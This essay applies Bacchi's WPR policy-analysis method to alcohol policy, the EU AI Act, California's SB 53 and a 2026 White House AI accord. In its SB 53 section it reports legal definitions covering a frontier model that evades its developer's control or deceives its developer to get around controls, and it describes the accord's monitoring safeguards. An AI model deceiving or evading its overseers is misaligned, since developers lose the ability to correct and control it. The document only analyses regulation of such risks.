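In the alcohol case, much of the authority comes from the records researchers use to count alcohol problems, which include police data, road crash and death statistics, hospital files, child protection records and calls to helplines. These services meet people when something has gone wrong, so on Bacchi's account their records help to define social problems as the failings of people who don't conform, and keep attention in health on illness and impairment. She adds that researchers often take their questions from the governments, companies or international bodies that fund them, and can then establish "what works" without questioning how the problem was defined.

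The sixth question overlaps with the third, and the alcohol article combines the two. An analyst can use the third to ask how a category arose and the sixth to ask what supports it now. The part of the sixth question about dispute usually gets the least attention. On alcohol, Bacchi reports dissent from scholars and the Swedish radicals but includes no drinkers' accounts. In 2022 she proposed adding a question about "subjugated knowledges", Foucault's term for knowledge that has low status and survives at the margins, such as that of a nurse or a psychiatric patient. This would help with alcohol, because a barmaid or a drinker's husband probably knows things that hospital files don't record.

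### Turning the questions around (Step 7)

Finally, the analyst treats her own recommendations as proposals and asks the same questions of them. Bacchi's reason is that problem representations shape how everyone, including researchers, sees themselves and others.

The alcohol article describes this step but does not carry it out. The following reading comes from neither Bacchi nor a published study. The article mainly proposes that researchers stop adopting "alcohol problems" uncritically and reconsider what they count under that heading. This proposal implies that the problem is a careless habit among researchers, and it presupposes that better scholarly categories will eventually lead to better government. The article is also largely silent about the people whom drinkers hurt, who appear mostly as entries in lists and as a measurement difficulty. A brewer opposing a minimum alcohol price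 could quote parts of the article to support its case, an effect Bacchi presumably wouldn't welcome.

None of this refutes her, but the step took only a few minutes and revealed something. Most users of WPR still leave it out. In the 2022 lecture, Bacchi says she has had trouble getting enough attention for it, "even by myself". She praises an exception, a study of Australian codeine rules whose authors found they had left pleasure out of their own analysis.

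### How the list changed

According to Bacchi's 2012 summary, the questions on history (3) and on production and dispute (6) first appeared in 2009. Rönnblom and Edwards say that the method had six questions from its first appearance in *Women, Policy and Politics* (1999), but Bacchi is the better source. The early version also sometimes treated problem representations as people's perceptions, which she no longer does.

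*Analysing Policy* (2009) set out the six numbered questions. It also included an instruction to apply them to oneself, which was left unnumbered because it wasn't a question. In a 29 March entry on her website, Bacchi (2026) says she was "undone by grammar", since researchers tended to miss the unnumbered instruction.

The most neglected part of the method was the instruction to apply its questions to one's own problem representations, so Bacchi and Sue Goodwin made it Step 7 in *Poststructural Policy Analysis* (2016). They let researchers choose among the other questions "so long as a self-problematizing ethic is maintained", which in effect made Step 7 the only compulsory part. They also reworded the second question to refer to "deep-seated" presuppositions. *Reducing or reproducing inequalities in health?*, a study of a Swedish bill on alcohol, drugs, tobacco and gambling, includes this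 wording in a chart adapted from the book. Bacchi and Goodwin also paid more attention to how policies produce "subjects", "objects" and "places" as well as problems. A second edition came out in 2025.

In the 2022 lecture Bacchi suggested three changes to the chart. One was the addition about subjugated knowledges. Another was to add "objectification" to the effects in Question 5, so that analysts would also ask how a policy makes something into an object. For example, laws on loitering, engineers' debates about the weight of vehicles and newspaper reports of hit-and-run deaths together helped to make "traffic" an object. The last was to have researchers apply the list to themselves "as a practice of the self".

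This last phrase is in the table of questions in Bacchi's *What's the problem represented to be?* (2026), which renames Step 7 "Process 7". Bacchi explains that researchers had been treating the "step" as an optional addition at the end. She also now puts "self" in quotation marks because she thinks the plain word sounds too fixed. The book adds practices that involve other people, such as "deep listening", which she takes from the Aboriginal concept of Dadirri, and "allyship", in which peers scrutinize a researcher's work. It also extends WPR beyond public policy to maps, buildings and media texts.

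Bacchi admits some unease about the "imperious tone" of the seventh item, which is an instruction, while the other six are questions. But the wording has hardly changed since 2009, and I doubt that a new name will fix the neglect, because researchers have a reason to avoid a step that may weaken the paper they have just written.

### Framing, shared problem-setting and coding

Several related methods also examine how policies define problems, and researchers often confuse them with WPR. The closest is framing analysis, which studies how people present an issue, often deliberately, so that others will see it in a certain way. Bacchi (2016), in *Problematizations in health policy*, goes back to Martin Rein and Donald Schön, who in 1977 described framing as turning the worries that arise in a troubling situation into orderly problems. They wanted the result to be consistent and empirically testable.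 She groups the political scientist John Kingdon with them. Kingdon argues that a condition becomes a problem when people decide to do something about it, that "policy entrepreneurs" help get issues onto the agenda, and that proposals often exist before anyone has found a problem for them.

Bacchi objects that these writers still assume a problematic situation exists outside the policy, and that Kingdon focuses so much on how issues reach the agenda that he neglects what kind of problem gets there. With her method, she looks for assumptions that the people doing the framing may share with their opponents.

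The phrase "harmful use" in the WHO strategy shows the difference between framing analysis and WPR. The alcohol researcher Robin Room pointed out that it implies there is a non-harmful use, which suits an industry that does not want its product seen as contributing to the harm. A student of framing would find out who asked for the phrase, who resisted it and how it was adopted. A WPR analyst would ask what effects the phrase has once it is in use, such as dividing drinkers into a harmful kind and the rest. Bacchi does quote Room's remark in her own article, though, and it strengthens her analysis.

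Interpretive policy researchers study how officials and citizens together arrive at an account of a problem. In *The Turn to Problematization*, Bacchi (2015) discusses Robert Hoppe and Hal Colebatch, who also use the word "problematization" but use it for something people do. Researchers in this tradition see a shared understanding of the problem as an achievement because it lets people act together, whereas Bacchi is more inclined to question it. If health officials, police and employers all agreed that absenteeism was an alcohol problem, an interpretive researcher could explain how they reached agreement, while a WPR analyst would ask what they had all taken for granted.

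Bacchi, who works in the Foucauldian tradition herself, concludes that interpretive work tends towards reform while Foucauldian work offers "a more substantive critique". Some of the scholars she discusses fit neither group. The Essex School of discourse theory, for example, holds that discourse gives people their positions but still credits them with agency.

In thematic coding, a researcher labels passages of text and groups the labels into themes. Coding the WHO strategy might yield themes such as "health costs", "vulnerable groups" and "availability". It wouldn't normally yield "working conditions" if the text never mentions them. Some versions of thematic analysis look for meanings beneath the surface, so the difference from WPR is one of emphasis. Another entry on Bacchi's website, *Blending approaches?*, quotes a similar comparison with critical frame analysis. In it, Walsh writes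 that WPR, unlike an upgraded version of frame analysis, has methods for uncovering the "background knowledges" behind policy controversies.

Much work labelled WPR is closer to coding. Rönnblom and Edwards complain of analysts who only collect the problems that a document states, which amounts to coding the text. Coding can still help a WPR analyst. Counting how often the WHO's reports mention housing or jobs, for example, would have settled whether Bacchi had found a silence or a lack of emphasis.

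### Intentions and agency

The most common criticism of WPR is that it ignores the agency of policy makers, lobbyists and interest groups. Bacchi describes this criticism in *WPR and "intentionality"*, a 2026 entry on her website. The critics, many of them ethnographers, also say that the method pays too much attention to concepts and too little to implementation, where officials can deliberately change what a problem representation means in practice.

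Bacchi replies that the critics assume people are fully formed and have intentions before they make or alter policies. She thinks that people and practices take shape together. Her example is the box on a form that asks for one's gender. In her view, repeatedly ticking such boxes is part of what makes people "men" and "women", whereas the usual view is that they are already men and women when they tick the box. Likewise, the economics or psychology that an official thinks in partly shapes her, so an explanation can't start with her intentions. WPR therefore studies what it was possible to say rather than why a particular person said it.

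She doesn't call the other questions useless, and she accepts that people can refuse the roles that policies offer them. She adopts the sociologist Mitchell Dean's suggestion that researchers connect how people govern themselves with how institutions govern them. One of her examples, a study of rural development workers in eastern India, questions the idea that feminists must be either co-opted or resistant.

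This seems right to me as a defence of a division of labour. Nobody has to study everything, and an analysis of the assumptions behind "human capital" doesn't depend on who wrote the term. Bacchi quotes Rönnblom, who is relieved to set intentions aside because looking for them never made sense to her.

The reply is weaker on implementation. If a city adopts the WHO's limits on outlets and its licensing board then exempts every large hotel, the limits fall on corner shops and the people who use them. Bacchi could rightly say that the board's decisions are also proposals with their own problem representations. But an analyst would first have to learn of the exemptions by following what the board did, which is what the ethnographers were asking for.

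A further difficulty, which Bacchi doesn't discuss, is that policy makers may already know the weaknesses of their assumptions. She has said that WPR aims to understand policy "better than policy makers" by probing assumptions they haven't examined, but whether they have examined an assumption is a fact about people. In the alcohol article she writes that the category of "alcohol problems" goes largely unexamined, "at least in public forums". Her footnote explains the qualification by reporting that at a 1988 meeting of alcohol epidemiologists in Berkeley, Room remarked that, beyond death, it was hard to find many criteria of a problem that didn't depend on culture. At least some of the experts used the category despite knowing it was shaky.

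Bacchi's genealogy also depends on people's aims. She explains the success of "alcohol problems" partly by what a US agency hoped to get from insurers, and a historian who left out such hopes would have much less to say under Question 3. So in practice, WPR analysts set intentions aside when they read a proposal but rely on them, without saying so, when they explain where it came from.

Bacchi concedes at the end of the entry on intentions that questions remain about specific actors who influence policy and manipulate legal processes, and she thinks it important to track them. If a drinks company had written "harmful use" into the 2005 resolution to protect its sales, a WPR analysis could describe how the phrase affects drinkers, but a journalist or historian would have to find the company.

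## The EU AI Act: a published application from start to finish

Bacchi demonstrated her method herself in the article on alcohol. As an example for artificial intelligence, she recommends *What problems is the AI act solving?* (2024), in which Pham and Davies, two researchers at the University of Vienna, apply her questions to the European Union's AI Act. The Act became law in 2024, but they analyzed the version that the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed in April 2021.

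The proposal sorts AI systems by the risk their use creates. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. It permits high-risk uses, such as software that selects job applicants, if the provider meets requirements on training data, documentation and human oversight. A company that runs a chatbot has to tell people they are talking to a machine. The proposal adds no duties for most other software, such as spam filters. The adopted Act keeps these tiers, although amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties.

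### Three years of policy papers

Pham and Davies start from the proposed solution, as Bacchi advises, which here is the set of risk tiers. The tiers alone reveal little about why anyone wanted them, so they also read the papers on AI that the Commission and its High-Level Expert Group published between April 2018 and April 2021. The Commission appointed this group, which included people from industry, and it produced ethics guidelines and investment recommendations. Pham and Davies include these papers because they made the proposal "intelligible". Someone who had followed EU policy over those three years would have seen the phrase "trustworthy AI" many times before reading the proposed law meant to bring it about.

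The researchers read the documents repeatedly and coded them in several rounds, returning to Bacchi's questions throughout. They call this approach abductive, meaning that they moved back and forth between the material and ideas that might explain it. The questions "sensitized" them to certain things in the text but did not serve as a fixed list of codes. Bacchi takes the study as a sign that researchers can use WPR on large bodies of text, provided they apply the theory during the coding and not only when they interpret the results.

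### How "risk" joins two problems

The study finds two problem representations. In the first, Europe needs AI to be productive, and in the second, some AI is risky and threatens the rights of European citizens. The Commission's 2020 White Paper supports both. It promises gains for "the competitiveness of European industry" and, a few pages earlier, calls for defending "the rights that citizens derive from EU law".

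These two accounts conflict, since one implies that governments should promote AI to make Europe richer and the other that they should restrict it to protect people's rights. The tiers remove the contradiction by dividing AI into kinds, so officials can restrict software that ranks job applicants while promoting software that estimates how much bread a bakery should bake. In the study's terms, the category of risk allows the two problematizations to "cohere".

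The tiers would suggest both problems even to someone who had not read the White Paper, though this reading does not come from a published study. The bans imply that some AI does harm. Most systems fall in the bottom tier, where the law requires almost nothing, which implies that Europe would lose something by regulating everything.

The idea of trust also connects the two. Krarup and Horst (2023), in *European artificial intelligence policy as digital single market making*, quote a 2018 plan in which the Commission suggested that leading on ethics could become "a competitive advantage for European businesses". A firm that meets the high-risk requirements can advertise its product as trustworthy, so a rule that protects job applicants may also help the firm sell to employers.

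To explain risk, Bacchi quotes the sociologist Mitchell Dean, who describes it as a way of "rendering" reality "into a calculable form" so that people can govern it. This fits the AI Act only in part, because the Act makes AI governable but calculates very little. Its high-risk list names areas of use, including education, employment, policing and border control, but gives no probabilities and no rule for deriving the list. The Commission, the European Parliament and the member states bargained over its contents. The law therefore presents a political choice about which uses deserve scrutiny as a measurement of danger. This point is sharper than Dean's and supports distrusting the word "risk", as the study does.

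The risk tiers also leave conflicts within each tier unresolved. Hiring software may save an employer money but also reject good applicants for bad reasons. Placing it in the high-risk tier doesn't settle which matters more, because the provider can still sell it after completing the paperwork and arranging for human oversight.

The Commission had announced both aims itself. In *The European Union's AI Act*, Smuha (2025), a legal scholar who does not use WPR, describes much the same pair, a competitive single market for AI and the protection of core EU values. The study's first result therefore comes close to stopping at the problem that a text states, which Rönnblom and Edwards criticized WPR users for doing. The study's argument about how risk holds the two aims together goes further, since the Commission presents the tiers simply as a proportionate response to danger.

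### Europe as a subject of its own policy

Pham and Davies concentrate on subjectification, one of Bacchi's three kinds of effect, and apply it in an unusual way, to Europe itself. In the documents, "European AI" gains "a distinctive trademark" by protecting "core societal values", and the goal of trustworthy and ethical "AI made in Europe" comes up repeatedly. Pham and Davies argue that a policy about software also creates a picture of Europe as a coherent political community with its own values, which sets an example to others. They call this an "exceptionalist" notion of Europe. The contrast is usually with the United States, which leaves AI to the market, and with China, where the state uses it for surveillance.

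The quotations show convincingly that the Commission describes Europe this way. The study also says that policy "enacts" this Europe, but policy papers alone can't establish that. It would take evidence that people outside the Commission, such as the engineers who build the systems or the governments the EU hopes will copy it, have come to see Europe as the home of ethical AI. As with Bacchi's claims about problem drinkers, it is easy to mistake a possible effect for an actual one.

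Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, examined the Act's influence abroad. The "Brussels effect" is the thesis that EU rules spread because the EU market is too large for foreign companies and legislators to ignore. Crum finds that the Act's influence better fits "experimentalist governance", in which authorities try out rules and revise them in light of each other's experience. If this is right, Europe is less exceptional as a rule-maker than how its policy papers present it. The finding about Europe's self-image would still hold, and the self-image would perhaps be more interesting.

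Pham and Davies argue that the documents also shape citizens as subjects. Because the documents treat AI as a source of economic gain, they equate citizenship with taking part in markets, and the citizen they describe resembles *Homo economicus*, the self-interested chooser of economic theory. Pham and Davies call this "at the very least, an incomplete imagination".

### Who is left out

The main silences that Pham and Davies identify concern people. They ask whose values and rights EU policy leaves out when it promises to protect "citizens". They ask in particular about "people on the move", such as migrants and refugees, and about the effects of AI outside Europe. They also agree with critics who call "trustworthy AI" ambiguous or a buzzword, and with critics of techno-solutionism, the habit of treating social problems as if technology could fix them.

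The text of the proposal only partly supports the point about migrants. Its high-risk list includes systems that authorities use in migration, asylum and border control, so the drafters thought of migrants as people whom AI could harm. But the proposal also exempted AI in the EU's large border and asylum databases if it was already in service by a cut-off date. The silence about migrants is therefore mostly in the language about citizens, while the law itself protects migrants but leaves a large gap. An analyst who wanted to show that border policy had shaped the Act would do better to start from the exemption than from the word "citizen".

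Near the end, the authors apply the method to themselves, which Bacchi found "refreshing". They say that by studying only European policy documents they ignored industry, the media, national governments, NGOs and civil society, and that their account of how AI and European identity take shape is necessarily incomplete. This is honest and useful, but it reads more like the limitations paragraph of a good article than like Step 7, which examines the problem implied by one's own recommendations. The authors' questions about who is missing suggest that the Act's main fault is a narrow idea of who counts, and that a wider one would improve it. Someone who thinks the main fault is weak enforcement would want a different analysis.

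### Other routes through the same law

Pham and Davies say their work extends earlier studies, especially those by Krarup and Horst and by the political scientist Regine Paul, so its agreement with those studies is not independent confirmation.

Krarup and Horst also start from Foucault, but they use what they call "problem analysis", which looks for tensions and contradictions in texts to work out the structure within which people pose a problem. They searched the EU's official database and found about 1,470 documents mentioning artificial intelligence. The average was 3.3 a year until 2014, and the total for 2021 was 529. They then read 27 documents closely. They conclude that the single market, the EU's project of removing barriers to trade between its members, ties the whole policy together. They see ethics and market-making as inseparable in EU policy, although other scholars treat them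 as rivals.

The best evidence is legal. The EU has no general power to pass laws about ethics, but Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets it harmonize national laws for the sake of the internal market. The Commission used that article as the basis for the AI Act and for its proposals on data governance, digital markets, digital services and machinery. Each time, it argued that member states would otherwise adopt different rules and fragment the market. It makes a similar market argument for data protection, saying that strong privacy rules create trust and that the data economy will not reach its potential without that trust.

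The word counts are weaker evidence. AI appears alongside "market" and "single market" more often than alongside "ethics", but EU documents mention the market constantly. Without the same count for documents that never mention AI, the comparison can't show that AI policy is unusually concerned with trade.

The legal argument points to a problem missing from both representations in the WPR study. The proposal's full title includes the phrase "harmonised rules" on artificial intelligence. Under Bacchi's first question, a proposal to harmonize laws implies that the problem is differences between national laws. This reading does not come from a published study, but it fits the treaty basis exactly. The risk tiers determine which systems carry duties, while the market principle explains why the EU could act at all and why it treats protection as good for trade. The market principle is also the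 broader explanation, because it covers digital laws that have no risk tiers.

Paul (2024), in *European artificial intelligence "trusted throughout the world"*, asks why the Commission chose a risk-based approach. The standard explanations are that regulators rationally match their effort to the danger, or that organizations adopt risk language to look legitimate. Paul finds that neither fully explains the Commission's choice, and connects the approach to the making of a competitive common market for AI. An earlier conference paper, *Three worlds of risk regulation*, calls this perspective "cultural political economy", which studies economic interests together with the ideas that shape them. Paul asks about an institution's reasons, which WPR deliberately sets aside.

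In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) compare the expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines, the adopted Act, and the 2025 voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. They look for "sociotechnical imaginaries", shared visions of a desirable future that technology will bring, and code each text on eight points, such as who is responsible and whether AI appears as a problem or a solution. The 2019 guidelines list social and environmental well-being among their core requirements and include a warning that no code can replace ethical reasoning. Under the 2025 code, a model counts as trustworthy once its developer has tested it and filed the reports. Oleart and Flores Moleón conclude that EU policy has come to treat AI as inevitable and mostly good, and that it depends on large technology companies to help administer the rules.

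Comparing documents over time lets them test for silences better than they could with a single set. The guidelines show that people inside the same policy process had thought about the environment, so its later absence needs explaining. But they overstate their case in saying that the Act never acknowledges the material consequences of developing AI, since it requires developers of general-purpose models to record known or estimated energy consumption. They are more persuasive about the other omission they identify, the low-paid workers who label data and moderate content, many of them in the Global South. This example makes the Vienna study's question about effects outside Europe more concrete. They also call the Act's talk of "human-centric" AI "political bullshit", which they define as speech meant to deceive. Showing an intent to deceive would require evidence from the people who wrote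 the text, because the text itself can show only that the phrase is vague.

In the Helsinki master's thesis *The Making of Trustworthy and Competitive Artificial Intelligence*, Emma Kallioinen (2022) examined five Commission documents from 2018 to 2021, using content analysis to find recurring themes and then WPR to interpret them. Kallioinen found eight perspectives on AI as a problem. The documents emphasize safety and security, ethics, law, competitiveness and leadership in AI more than socioeconomic, ecological and educational concerns.

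Of two WPR studies of the same institution over the same years, one therefore reports two problems and the other eight. The findings are compatible, since most of the eight fit under one of the two, opportunity or threat, but the difference shows how much the results depend on procedure. Coding for themes first produces a longer list and keeps weak themes that a search for the governing tension can miss. Oleart and Flores Moleón follow what later happened to one of these, Kallioinen's ecological theme.

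WPR's contribution here is narrower than its users sometimes suggest. Scholars using other methods have also identified the market logic, the neglect of labour and the two aims. Ericson, Carli and colleagues, in *AI Policy for Whom?*, argue without WPR that the Act puts growth and innovation ahead of justice and collective welfare. The distinctive gains in the Vienna study come from starting with the tiers and asking what they make compatible, and from the question about subjects, which leads the analysis from a product law to the identity of Europe. Work in the ordinary problem-solving tradition can also produce findings that legislators can act on directly, which WPR does not attempt. Tomic and Stimac (2025) argue that the Act has not yet structured its problem effectively. They divide the problem into the decision model, the data and the application interface, and identify nine issues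 that need regulating. They take for granted, however, that the problem is badly regulated systems.

### Studies of data, identity and schools

At the end of her entry on the Vienna study, Bacchi lists other WPR research on related policies. Padden and Öjehag-Pettersson study how the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, represents risk. Under the GDPR, a company assesses the dangers of its own data processing, whereas in the AI Act the legislators list the dangerous uses. Bacchi also lists Padden's genealogy of surveillance in OECD policy language, Lindt's thesis comparing French and Chinese AI policy, and an article on AI in education by Rahm and Rahm-Skågeby.

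Another title on the list concerns "user control" in the digital wallets that the EU wants people to use to prove their identity. A WPR analyst might argue that promising control implies that people lack it, just as training programmes for women imply that women lack training. The promise also makes each user responsible for choosing well what to share, even when a bank or an employer demands everything. This reading is an illustration, not the study's finding.

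Much of the WPR research on public services is Nordic. *WPR Applications* (Bacchi and Wilson, 2025), a list of studies that use the method, includes work on automated decisions in Swedish social assistance and on digital technology in Norwegian schools. Heidlund and Gidlund offer WPR to public servants, an unusual audience for the method, as a tool for better understanding their own digitalization policies. Several titles are close variations on the question of what problem digitalization is supposed to solve. Those policies present technology as a solution, and the analyst has to work out what problem it is meant to address. The AI Act is harder to analyze because it presents AI as both a solution and a danger.

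### What happened after April 2021

None of the titles on Bacchi's list refers to frontier AI. The Vienna study could not have covered it because its corpus ends with the Commission's proposal, more than a year before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The European Parliament then added democracy, the rule of law and the environment to what the Act should protect, and the final negotiations produced separate rules for general-purpose models.

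Those rules make the study's central argument about risk a weaker account of the law now in force. The tiers reconcile promotion with protection by sorting systems according to their use, but a general-purpose model has no single use. The same model can write a bakery's advertisements and screen its job applicants. The negotiators therefore added a second classification, based largely on what a model can do. Both original problem representations remain in the adopted text, where one recital describes AI's benefits across the economy and the next describes its potential harm to fundamental rights. But the law now reconciles them differently, and an analysis of the 2021 proposal can't show what problem the new rules imply or how the Parliament, the member states and the companies influenced those rules.

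## What problem frontier AI rules imply

Negotiators added rules for general-purpose models to the EU AI Act. Under Article 51, such a model carries "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does once its developer has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations on decimal numbers) to train it.

Three American texts deal with much the same companies. California passed a law on frontier models, SB 53, in September 2025. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI laboratories published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and that September six technology companies signed an accord with the White House. No published WPR study seems to have examined any of these texts, so the readings here are the author's own, based on Bacchi's first two questions, about the implied problem and its presuppositions. The nearest published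 work, *AI Governance at the Frontier* from Georgetown University's CSET, compares five American proposals. It examines, among other things, who gets a role under each proposal and whether the proposal's tools would achieve its objectives. It takes those objectives as given, which WPR does not.

### A threshold counted in operations

A developer can calculate in advance whether a model will cross the EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations. Suppose the developer has 10,000 chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second. Together they perform 10^19 a second and reach the threshold in a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26, which the same chips would reach in about 116 days. If the developer trains a model on these chips for a month, the EU presumes that the model carries systemic risk, but California doesn't count it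 as a frontier model.

Above the EU threshold, the developer has to test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties imply that the model itself is the problem, even before anyone uses it. Hiring software is high-risk because of how employers use it, but under Article 51 a model can carry systemic risk while still in the laboratory, and the developer has to act first.

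The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers a wide range of harm, including harm to public health, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and sets no minimum number of victims. But the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. If someone uses a small model to flood an election with fake news reports, the damage to society may be large, but the case doesn't fit the definition well because the model lacks those capabilities.

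A defender of the threshold would say that legislators use computing power only as a convenient stand-in for danger, and the law supports this. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk, based partly on how many users it has, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception. California's legislators were more explicit about convenience. They required state officials, when reviewing the definitions each year, to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

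A WPR analyst can therefore say that the threshold makes sense only on the assumption that dangerous abilities tend to appear first in the models that took the most computation to train, but she can't claim that policymakers in the EU or California think computation itself is dangerous.

The assumption is reasonable but imperfect. A developer can train a small model on a large model's answers, giving it much of the large model's ability for a fraction of the computation. Neither threshold counts the computation a model uses when it is running, although many models do better on hard problems when they get more of it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) acknowledges part of this in its findings, which state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need more legislation.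 The legislators had examined the assumption and adopted it for the time being, so an analysis that only identifies it would not tell them anything new.

As the Act was adopted, the duties on developers applied from August 2025 and the Commission could enforce them with fines from August 2026.

### What California counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property damage exceeds $1 billion. The harm must arise "from a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

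- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers the foreseeable risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. It would include the risk that a model, acting without supervision, attacks a hospital's computers and seriously injures 51 patients. A thousand attacks that injure one patient each fall outside it, although they hurt almost twenty times as many people. Similarly, it includes one theft of $1.1 billion but not a thousand thefts of $10 million, which total $10 billion. An incident that kills exactly 50 people and destroys exactly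 $1 billion of property also falls outside, because it exceeds neither threshold. Losses from a stock market crash don't count, since the law excludes "the loss of value of equity" from property damage. Harm from lawful activity of the federal government, including the armed forces, doesn't count either.

AGORA's database copy of the full statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a second, lower threshold for reporting, so the thousand hospital attacks do not fall entirely outside the law. If a developer loses control of a frontier model and one person is hurt, the developer must report it to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, the office must publish anonymized annual totals, where a thousand reported injuries would at least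 appear.

But if a thousand patients each take a wrong dose because a chatbot advised it, nobody has lost control of the model, and the developer has nothing to report. Developers need not report many break-ins either. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the disclosures of security breaches that preceded the White House accord. If a model's break-in injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage, California requires a report only if the model also deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must have happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

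The problem the law implies depends on its requirements as well as the definition. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it decides that a model is dangerous and what it does then. The developer must also publish a report with each new model, send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and let certain employees report dangers without retaliation. The law doesn't forbid a model from having any particular ability. The developer sets its own thresholds for danger, and the law requires it to keep to them.

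These measures imply that the problem is a lack of information, because the government and the public know too little of what a few companies know. The legislators made this diagnosis themselves when they found that not all developers were reporting consistently and sufficiently, and they named the law the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. They also wrote that safety "will depend in part" on developers taking due care. The law therefore has one problem representation inside another, since the feared event is mass death but the law is meant to correct secrecy. An official assessing whether SB 53 was working would first check whether the reports had arrived.

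The law presupposes that developers can foresee dangers and that publicity will make them more careful. If a model acquires an ability that its developer never thought to test for, the framework won't cover it, and the developer may still have complied. The fines add little pressure. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and the penalty clause applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a company just over that line can be fined at most 0.2 per cent of its revenue for one violation. Brookings estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies. A smaller company that trains a frontier model still has to publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't apply to it.

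From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The review doesn't cover "catastrophic risk". Officials can propose changing which companies the law covers as the technology changes, while the 50-person figure and single-incident requirement in the definition of catastrophic risk stay the same unless the Legislature decides to revisit them.

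### Whether other laws cover the rest

A simpler explanation is that laws are usually narrow because other laws deal with other things. A speed limit doesn't show that legislators are indifferent to fraud. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, counts more than a dozen AI laws enacted in California that year. The official summary printed with SB 53 mentions two older duties. Developers of generative AI must publish documentation about their training data, and the Department of Technology must list the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use. ZwillGen (2025), another law firm, points out that states are also considering bills on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. SB 53 provides that its duties add to those in other laws and replace none of them, so the patient who took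 the wrong dose can still sue.

To test this explanation, an analyst can ask whether another rule covers what SB 53 leaves out, and whether the drafters left it out for that reason. The explanation fits hiring software and chatbots well. An analyst who read only SB 53 and reported that California ignores discrimination by AI would be wrong. If she read the state's AI laws together, she would find several problem representations, each with its own law and its own people who have to change.

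The explanation accounts less well for the "single incident" wording. Bacchi (2025) accepts that an analyst often needs related texts to get a fuller picture of a problem representation, and earlier drafts of a law are good candidates. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes a draft that counted harm to more than 100 people from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Under that wording, a thousand small thefts by a model as part of one fraud could have counted together. An analysis for a California Assembly committee also gives the figure of 100. According to a later Assembly analysis, the figure had fallen to 50 by the final amendments in September 2025, and only "single incident" remained.

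The amendments widened the definition in one respect and narrowed it in another. An earlier draft covered harm that accumulates over a series of events, but the amendments removed that wording. No other California law clearly covered such harm. Ordinary criminal law can punish a person who uses a model to commit a thousand frauds, but the theft clause concerns conduct without meaningful human oversight, where there may be no such person to prosecute.

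Bargaining explains some of the narrowness better than a division of labour among laws does. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened a group of experts to draft a policy framework. According to a California Legislature analysis, late changes to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made the assessments of internal models confidential. The Assembly committee's version had also required outside audits from 2030, which gave the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require these audits, only that large developers describe how they use third parties.

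None of this changes the answer to the first question, because this law treats mass harm from AI as a matter of what a handful of companies disclose, whatever other laws do. It even overrides any rules that California cities or counties have adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The rival explanation does limit the answer to the fourth question, about silences, because an analyst has to check other laws before treating an omission from one statute as an omission from policy. The same applies to Article 51, since the rest of the AI Act still regulates hiring software.

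### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) The accord is one page long and voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company promises four layers of checks:

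- internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, around areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep them from hacking into systems;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an external auditor or evaluator who assesses them independently;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that someone fixes the faults.

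The accord implies a problem of corporate self-control, in which companies don't watch their own models closely enough or bad news doesn't reach anyone with the authority to act on it. The signers agreed that every company "is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and every remedy is carried out by the company or by someone it hires. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that Trump called this "self-policing".

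The vocabulary comes from corporate accounting. Internal controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee are the standard protections against a firm that misstates its profits. Using them for AI presupposes that a dangerous model is something like a false entry in the books, which a company will find if the right people report to the right committee. Accountants have shared rules about what correct accounts look like, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing, and leaves the companies to develop standards together. The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. An auditor could therefore honestly approve a company whose controls work as planned, even if the plan is bad.

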